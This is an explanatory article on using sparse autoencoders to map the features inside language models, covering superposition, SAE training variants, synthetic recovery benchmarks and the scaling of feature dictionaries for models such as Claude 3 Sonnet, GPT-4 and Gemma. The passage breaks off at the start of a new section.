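# Mapping the concepts inside large language models with sparse autoencoders, and whether such maps could chart the space of ideas

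## What a language model's activations are and what it would mean to map them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one into simpler parts. When the larger network is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the autoencoder represents each moment of activity with a few active units out of thousands or millions. Many of these units, which researchers call features, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular bridge, a country or an error in computer code. Researchers try to map what the model represents by listing, naming and arranging these features.

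This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Claude's developer Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders to a language model with a single layer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) plotted 16,384 features from Google's Gemma models on a plane, coloured them by cluster and called the result a global feature map. Some people hope that such maps could one day chart ideas in general, not only those inside one model.

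### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. For every token in its vocabulary, the model has learned a starting list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, updates these lists in a sequence of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text. In "the river burst its bank", attention can carry information from "river" to the position of "bank", whose starting list doesn't determine which kind of bank is meant. Each layer also has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that MLPs often retrieve stored facts.

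Neither component overwrites the list. Each reads the current numbers, computes an update of the same length and adds it:

list after a layer = list before it + attention update + MLP update

The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus every update so far. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of a transformer, in which the residual stream is a shared channel between all the components.

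An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while it processes one token. A 1,000-token text produces 40,000 activations in the residual stream alone of a 40-layer model. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a map would have to describe the cloud of points that a large body of text produces.

The MLP multiplies the incoming list by a grid of learned weights to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each number in it, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. In the simplest case the function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the longer list is one neuron. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, training somewhat favours neurons that line up with meaningful properties. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its whole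 space, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and get a model with the same behaviour but different numbers at every place in the list. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 212th number in a residual-stream activation to mean anything by itself.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Interpretability researchers began by studying single neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Some neurons do have a simple description. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million parameters by 8 per cent, but the same kind of removal in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the error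 by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron can therefore detect something clearly even when the model depends little on it.

Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in a one-layer model with 512 neurons that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A map that used each neuron as an axis would put a citation and a Korean sentence at the same place on the first neuron's axis.

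### Concepts as directions

A direction in activation space is a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the list, and it need not coincide with any neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as such a direction. An activation is then roughly a sum:

activation ≈ (strength of concept 1 × its direction) + (strength of concept 2 × its direction) + …

Researchers can estimate how strongly a concept is present by taking the inner product of the activation and the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. They can strengthen or weaken the concept by adding some of its direction to the activation or subtracting some from it.

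The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers found that, among lists of numbers learned for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite this result and argue that, because neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. The word arithmetic does not work for every analogy, though. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75 per cent of analogies right on one test and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

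Researchers distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. They have found several counterexamples to the strong form. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and in three other models the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) says an activation can still be described as a sum of nearly perpendicular pieces, as long as some of them are allowed to curve.

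By contrast, Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the awkward concept was never one of the "some". They want researchers to state the claim for one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. An experiment with a model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers first used linear readouts to recover whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when they instead asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the model did represent the board along directions.

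A concept that researchers can read accurately from an activation may still play no part in the model's output. To show that it does, they have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### How two dimensions can hold three concepts

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a model with a few thousand numbers per activation could represent only a few thousand concepts if each needed its own perpendicular direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

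Two dimensions can represent three concepts if only one is present at a time. Suppose three arrows of length 1 start at the same point in a plane and point 120 degrees apart, one each for concepts A, B and C. The inner product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½, the cosine of 120 degrees. If A alone is present, at strength 1, the activation is A's arrow, and its inner products with A, B and C are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of the three concepts. The same method works for any one of the concepts alone, at any strength.

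| What is present (A, B, C) | Inner products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both at full strength, the readout identifies both but gives each at half strength. When B is much weaker than A, the readout misses B. All three at full strength cancel out, and as Shi and colleagues note, no readout can then distinguish all three from none, because both land on the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three arrows are red, green and blue, a dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no colour may use more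 than two of the three primaries, every point stands for exactly one colour, although recovering the right strengths takes a better readout than the simple one above.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that a layer can store in a form that later layers can read linearly also grows exponentially with the layer's width. The number of concepts present at once is more tightly limited, because a single linear readout can recover them all only if the width grows nearly with the square of that number.

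Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained a network to store five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

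Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two concepts could lie at right angles in a plane, turned 45 degrees away from the two neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions do not overlap and the plane has room for both. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so few neurons active at once that superposition was impossible, in the extreme case only one at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

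Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for only one situation, the model's average loss, a penalty for putting probability on the wrong tokens, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the model predicts better with a mixed neuron. Barez and colleagues add that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their successes are weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Researchers reopened the argument in 2026 with new evidence about single neurons.

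### What a map needs

Mapping activations requires coordinates, meaning a fixed set of directions along which any activation has a measurable strength. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set, called a dictionary of features, by reconstructing each activation from only a few of them. The researcher decides where in the model to take the activations, and a different layer would give a different map. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to save computation and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. It is unsettled whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues declined to say which.

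The directions come without labels, so another language model usually generates one for each feature from texts on which that feature is active. Some features may have no good label. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and explicitly allow for concepts that people have no words for.

A map also needs a measure of distance. Two features can count as close because their directions form a small angle, because they are often active on the same text, or because their labels mean similar things, and these measures can give different results. Flattening the map onto a page distorts the distances further. Hussein and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together, so the gap between two distant clusters in their picture carries little information.

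The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so their map misses up to 35 per cent. A map's contents also depend on the training texts. A large share of the Gemma features concern programming, and Hussein and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data. A crowded region may only mean that the model was trained on a lot of code, so it does not show that programming contains more concepts than, say, law.

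### Three things a "map of ideas" could chart

A "map of ideas" could chart the concepts that one model uses, the concepts in a body of text, or the ideas that people have had or could have. Research on sparse autoencoders bears directly on the first kind of map. Good evidence for such a map is that its features are active where their concepts occur and that changing the features changes the model's output. This evidence alone does not support a map of a body of text or of human ideas, because each of those requires a further step that needs its own test.

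A researcher could run a collection of court rulings through a model and record which features are active. This would produce a chart of the rulings as that model processes them. To call it a chart of the concepts in the rulings, the researcher would have to compare it with what competent readers find there. The model may have no feature for a distinction the judges relied on, much as black and white were the wrong terms for describing how the Othello model represented the board. A feature may also be active because of something the model is about to predict that is not stated in the text.

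Ideas are even harder to map. An idea is a claim, an argument or a way of thinking, and it usually relates several concepts. "Inflation causes unemployment" and "unemployment causes inflation" are different ideas that use the same concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis in which an activation encodes a set of concepts and is the sum of their vectors. A sum is the same in any order, so a list of active concepts cannot distinguish the two claims unless some features also represent roles, such as being the cause or the effect. Ideas that nobody has written down pose a more basic problem, because there is no text on which anyone could check that a feature responds to them.

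## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run a language model over a large body of text and save its activations at one layer. The language model does not change during this process. The SAE is a separate, much simpler network that takes one activation at a time, converts it into a list of feature strengths, and rebuilds the activation from that list. The list contains many more numbers than the activation, but nearly all of them are zero. Many other autoencoders instead compress their input into a shorter list.

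### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder is the half of the network that computes the feature strengths. In slightly simplified notation, Templeton and colleagues compute the strength of feature i on an activation x as

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights with the same length as the activation x, and eᵢ · x is their inner product. The bias aᵢ is a learned number that makes the feature easier or harder to activate. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The strengths of all the features form the sparse code.

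The decoder turns the code back into an activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The reconstruction is x̂ (read "x-hat"), dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a learned list of biases that is the same for every input. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the sum uses only a few directions for each activation. A feature's encoder weights can differ from its direction, because training can tilt the weights away from overlapping features.

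Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a single number, the loss:

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …) ]

The average runs over the training activations, and the double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a list. The first term is therefore the squared reconstruction error. The second term, known as the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features, with each strength multiplied by the length of the feature's direction. Without this multiplication, doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength would halve the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged. The researcher chooses λ to set how much the penalty counts. Templeton and colleagues used a λ of 5, but the effect of that value depends on the size of the activations, which they had first rescaled to a standard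 average length.

### An example with three features

The three arrows at 120 degrees from the previous section can form a small SAE. Each arrow has length 1 and serves as both the encoder weights and the direction of one feature, and all the biases are zero. The encoder is then the simple readout from that section, which gets any single concept right. An input of 0.8 along the first arrow gives the code (0.8, 0, 0), and the decoder multiplies the first arrow by 0.8, which rebuilds the input exactly.

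Other codes would also rebuild it exactly. The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. The codes (1, 0.2, 0.2) and (1.8, 1, 1) therefore have the same reconstruction error as (0.8, 0, 0). The total strengths of the three codes are 1.4, 3.8 and 0.8, however, so the L1 penalty is lowest for (0.8, 0, 0), which has a single active feature.

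When the input is the sum of the first two arrows, the readout halves both strengths, as before. The decoder then turns the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) into an arrow that points the right way but is half as long as it should be. These errors appear only when several concepts are present at once, which is why the method depends on sparsity. They are also much smaller in a space with many dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smaller models, the inner product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

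### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the strengths of the features that remain. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the input is again 0.8 along the first arrow. If the first feature has strength z and the others are inactive, the loss is

(0.8 − z)² + 0.2z

The exact reconstruction, z = 0.8, has a loss of 0.16. The lowest possible loss is 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15, at z = 0.7. The best code is therefore too weak even though the SAE has exactly the right feature. An encoder can produce this code with a bias of −0.1.

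For a single concept along a direction of length 1, the best strength is λ/2 below the true one. If λ is 0.2, a true strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything up to 0.1 becomes zero. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) traces this shrinkage to the statistician Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on the same penalty. Raising λ to get fewer active features also increases the shrinkage.

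### Other rules for choosing active features

Several later designs separate the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature, a gate and a magnitude. As Shu and colleagues describe it, the feature's strength equals the magnitude if the gate is above zero, and is zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer pulls the magnitudes down. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, but an on-off switch has no useful slope, so the designers added a second reconstruction term that uses the gate values directly.

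A JumpReLU SAE addresses the same problem with one number per feature and a learned threshold. A feature is inactive below the threshold and keeps its full strength above it. With a threshold of 0.3, an inner product of 0.2 becomes zero and one of 0.8 stays at 0.8. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would also remove the 0.2, but would cut the 0.8 to 0.5. The jump at the threshold again has no usable slope, so training uses an artificial one, and Chen and colleagues point out that this adds another setting to tune.

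TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so there is no shrinkage and the researcher directly chooses how many features are active. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated argument.

BatchTopK relaxes this limit by applying it across a whole batch of activations. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two activations, one with candidate feature strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. TopK would keep the two largest from each, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are all three from the first and one from the second. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces the batch-wide limit, so a feature's strength on one text does not depend on which other texts are in the batch.

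Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead. Their features form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activation on its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained one with 4,096 features, where the groups were the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. The loss is the sum of the four reconstruction errors. A small group can reconstruct activations well only if it covers common, general concepts, so training tends to put these first and leave the details to later features. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate where a narrower one has taken over its role. A Matryoshka SAE still needs a rule for choosing its active features, and this one used BatchTopK.

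Chen and colleagues control how often each feature is active across the whole dataset, rather than how many are active on one input. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the features into groups, gives each group a target frequency, and adjusts the biases until the features are active at their group's target frequency. They proved that a simplified version recovers every concept if the activations are sparse sums of concept directions and meet certain other conditions.

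### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by its L0, its explained variance and its share of dead features. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. It was below 300 for each of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

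explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, one no better than the average activation scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Explained variance rises as more features become active, so it is hard to interpret without the L0 at which it was measured. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features on two models. With standard training on Gemma 2 2B, explained variance rose from 54 per cent at an L0 of 20 to 70 per cent at an L0 of 160. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, it rose from 72 to 88 per cent. Pythia's activations may simply be easier to reconstruct, so its higher figures do not show that its SAEs found better features.

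The measure also treats all errors of the same size alike, although the language model may depend much more on some directions than on others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The two tests can disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU on next-token prediction.

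A dead feature is one that never activates on a large sample of text. It takes up a place in the dictionary but adds nothing to the map. The number of features counted as dead depends on the sample; Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features classed as dead in their artificial data still activated, but much less often than the cut-off required. A common remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

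### Why a good reconstruction can come from the wrong features

A dictionary with low reconstruction error can express the activations, but many other dictionaries may do so too. Suppose that in the three-arrow example the first two concepts, A and B, usually occur together, and that the dictionary gains a fourth feature whose direction is the sum of their arrows, which also has length 1. When both concepts are at full strength and λ is 0.2, the best code that uses A and B separately gives each a strength of 0.8 and has a loss of 0.36. The best code that uses the combined feature gives it a strength of 0.9 and has a loss of 0.19. Training would therefore favour a feature for "A and B" over the two separate concepts that produced the data.

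Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers use artificial activations to test whether an SAE can recover known concepts. They choose a set of concept directions, add up a few at a time, train an SAE on the sums, and check whether its features point in the chosen directions. They usually measure the match by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

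Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such test, from a later version of the work by Chen and colleagues. It used 128 concepts in 42 dimensions. Half the activations combined three concepts and the other half combined 20, so each concept was present about 9 per cent of the time. The SAE had 8,192 features, far more than it needed, and a concept counted as recovered if some feature matched it with a cosine of at least 0.9. With K set to 20, a TopK SAE recovered 126 of the 128 concepts. With K at 30 it recovered 31, and with K at 50 it recovered 30. A larger K makes reconstruction easier, because more features are available to fit each activation, but here it sharply reduced the number of concepts recovered.

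Group Bias Adaptation was just as sensitive to its own settings. It recovered all 128 concepts when the target frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 50 per cent, but only five when they ranged from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which left out the true frequency of 9 per cent. In a real model, researchers don't know how many concepts are present on a token or how often each one occurs. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the test does not show how the methods would rank on language, and that the results change with a looser cut-off of 0.8.

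Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared four SAE designs under the same conditions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They placed 3,200 concept directions at random in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 concepts present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the concepts. BatchTopK found only three, even with a cut-off of 0.8.

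In a more realistic version, the most common concepts were present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. If the same holds for language models, a map could account for most of the variation in the activations while leaving out most of the rarer concepts.

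These conditions are harsh in one respect, because concepts interfere with one another more in 100 dimensions than in a real model. The inner product of two random directions is typically about 0.1 in size, so 19 other concepts together shift the reading of a concept by about 0.44, when its true strength is about 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, they would shift it by about 0.09. The conditions are also easier in one respect, because the artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, while concepts in real text are related. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that the advantage of TopK carried over to real activations, and they attribute it to the simplified set-up.

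Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, is closer to a language model. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are present at a time. Many of the concepts form hierarchies, so that a concept like "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. In the table, recovery is the average cosine between each true concept and the feature closest to it. For comparison, the cosine between a concept and the nearest other concept is about 0.15.

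| SAE | Explained variance, K = 20 | Recovery, K = 20 | Explained variance, K = 100 | Recovery, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Within each setting, the designs that reconstructed better mostly recovered the concepts better too, but this does not hold across settings. TopK with a K of 20 and BatchTopK with a K of 100 have nearly the same explained variance, about 0.9, but their recovery scores are 0.64 and 0.49.

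Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, got the opposite result for Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed poorly but had the best features. They treated each feature as a detector for the concept it matched best and computed its F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most occurrences of the concept and on little else. Matryoshka SAEs reached about 0.88, and classifiers trained with the right answers reached 0.97. The ranking of the variants remains unsettled because the two teams measured recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also adapted the remedy for dead features to the Matryoshka design. The F1 score also doesn't measure how many of the concepts an SAE found. These SAEs had 4,096 features, so even a perfect one could have matched only a quarter of the 16,384 concepts.

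Matching Pursuit SAEs showed most clearly that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery. These SAEs choose their active features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before looking for the one that best fits what is left. They had the highest explained variance of any design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but poor recovery. When the researchers packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, explained variance rose and recovery fell because the SAEs' extra flexibility went into fitting the accidental overlaps between concepts.

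How well an SAE recovers concepts can also depend on how its input activations are scaled. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) made artificial data by adding two of 16 concept directions at a time in eight dimensions, then stretched some axes up to 100 times as much as others. Because the loss squares each error, an error along the most stretched axis counted 10,000 times as much as one along the least stretched. Undoing the stretch before training raised the average cosine between features and concepts from 0.50 to 0.84. When they instead combined the concepts directly in the final coordinates, the same correction lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48. The correction is reversible, so it doesn't add or remove information. An SAE thus recovers concepts best when its input has the scaling in which the concepts were combined, and that scaling is unknown for a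 real model.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an explained variance of 0.85. When they fixed every feature direction at random and trained only the rest of the network, explained variance was still 0.57. When they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above, it rose to 0.79. They argue that directions constrained in this way have almost no chance of lining up with the model's true concepts, so a score close to that of full training is no evidence that an SAE has found them. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting direction, so these SAEs may have learned rough versions of real concepts. Explained variance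 does distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, but it is a poor guide to whether each feature points at one concept or only partly towards it.

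## What larger dictionaries find and what they miss

A dictionary with a few thousand features cannot have a separate feature for every city, chemical element and coding error that a large language model represents. When Bricken and colleagues published results on a one-layer model in 2023, a major worry was that sparse autoencoders would be impractical on the much larger models that companies sell. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained dictionaries with millions of features on such models.

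### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the SAE explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. But the larger SAEs had a much higher share of dead features, meaning features that never activated over 10 million tokens.

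| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some of its plots, so outsiders would find it hard to estimate the training cost.

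A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a TopK SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a late layer with many features, but not one so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token. By the same 10-million-token test, 7 per cent of the features were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones, more than in the Claude dictionary, which was twice the size.

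In trials without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the features died. Gao and colleagues prevented most of this by starting each feature's encoder weights equal to its direction and adding the extra loss term for dead features described in the previous section. The many dead features in Claude's largest dictionary therefore probably resulted from the training method, not from the model running out of concepts.

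### Open collections

Outside researchers cannot download Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so several groups have published SAEs for models that anyone can run. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3, with the SAE weights to be released later.

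| Models | Year | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2024 | All | 16,000 to 131,000; up to 1 million at three layers of each model |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | Three | 131,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma 3, five models from 270M to 27B | 2025 | All | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers of each model |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models from 1.7B to 35B | 2026 | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |
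| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, instruction-tuned | 2026 | All | 16,000; also 65,000 for the 1.7B model |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 2026 | First nine | 65,000 |

Most of these collections have separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, but Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of them probably overlap, so the total is not a count of distinct concepts.

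Training a full collection takes a lot of computation and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Gemma Scope used more than 20 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 15 per cent of the computation for training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it describes. The activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for 8 billion tokens, fill about 100 tebibytes. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia, because computing the activations again for every SAE would have cost much more. For the Gemma 3 collection, Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Smaller projects need much less. He, Wang and colleagues used 14 graphics processors and between 5 and 9 billion tokens per model.

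Since 2024 these collections have expanded to more models and layers, but their dictionaries have not grown larger. None of the dictionaries has more than about a million features, far fewer than the largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

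### How reconstruction improves with size

Researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to a series of smaller training runs, to decide how large a dictionary to train. These are usually power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times as much computation cut the loss by 20 per cent, the next tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 20 per cent.

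The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried different ways of dividing a given compute budget between the two. As the budget grew, the lowest loss they could reach fell approximately as a power law. The best numbers of features and steps also rose approximately as power laws, with features rising somewhat faster. With a hundred times the budget, for example, the best division would multiply the features by more than ten and the steps by less than ten. The researchers used this result to choose the number of steps for their largest dictionary, but cautioned that the balance might shift at larger budgets.

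Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until the loss stopped improving and fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained. It depends on the number of features, n, and on K, the number active at once. With a K of 32, it comes to

unexplained variance ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on n, and leaving it out made the fit substantially worse. The formula gives these values for GPT-4:

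| Features | Unexplained, K = 32 | Unexplained, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

With 16 million features and a K of 32, a larger dictionary could remove about 10 percentage points of the unexplained variance, but the other 20 would remain at any size. Removing half of those 10 points would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion.

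The researchers extrapolated this floor from the dictionaries they trained, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily large ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature, but its dictionary would describe nothing. At practical sizes, the floor suggests that activations contain something that SAEs learn extremely slowly or not at all. Random noise or structure that is not sparse would have this effect.

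The formula differs between language models. Among models built like GPT-4, the larger ones needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features helped them less. A dictionary size that works well for one model may therefore be too small for a larger one.

Better reconstruction need not mean better features, so Gao and colleagues also collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single feature did each one. In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally contained better features for these tasks. The test covers only properties the researchers chose, so it cannot show whether a dictionary has features that nobody thought to look for. In Qwen3 1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that a larger dictionary could do worse. When they replaced the attention outputs with reconstructions, the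 dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than the one of 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionary had split stable features into less consistent fragments.

### Which concepts get their own feature

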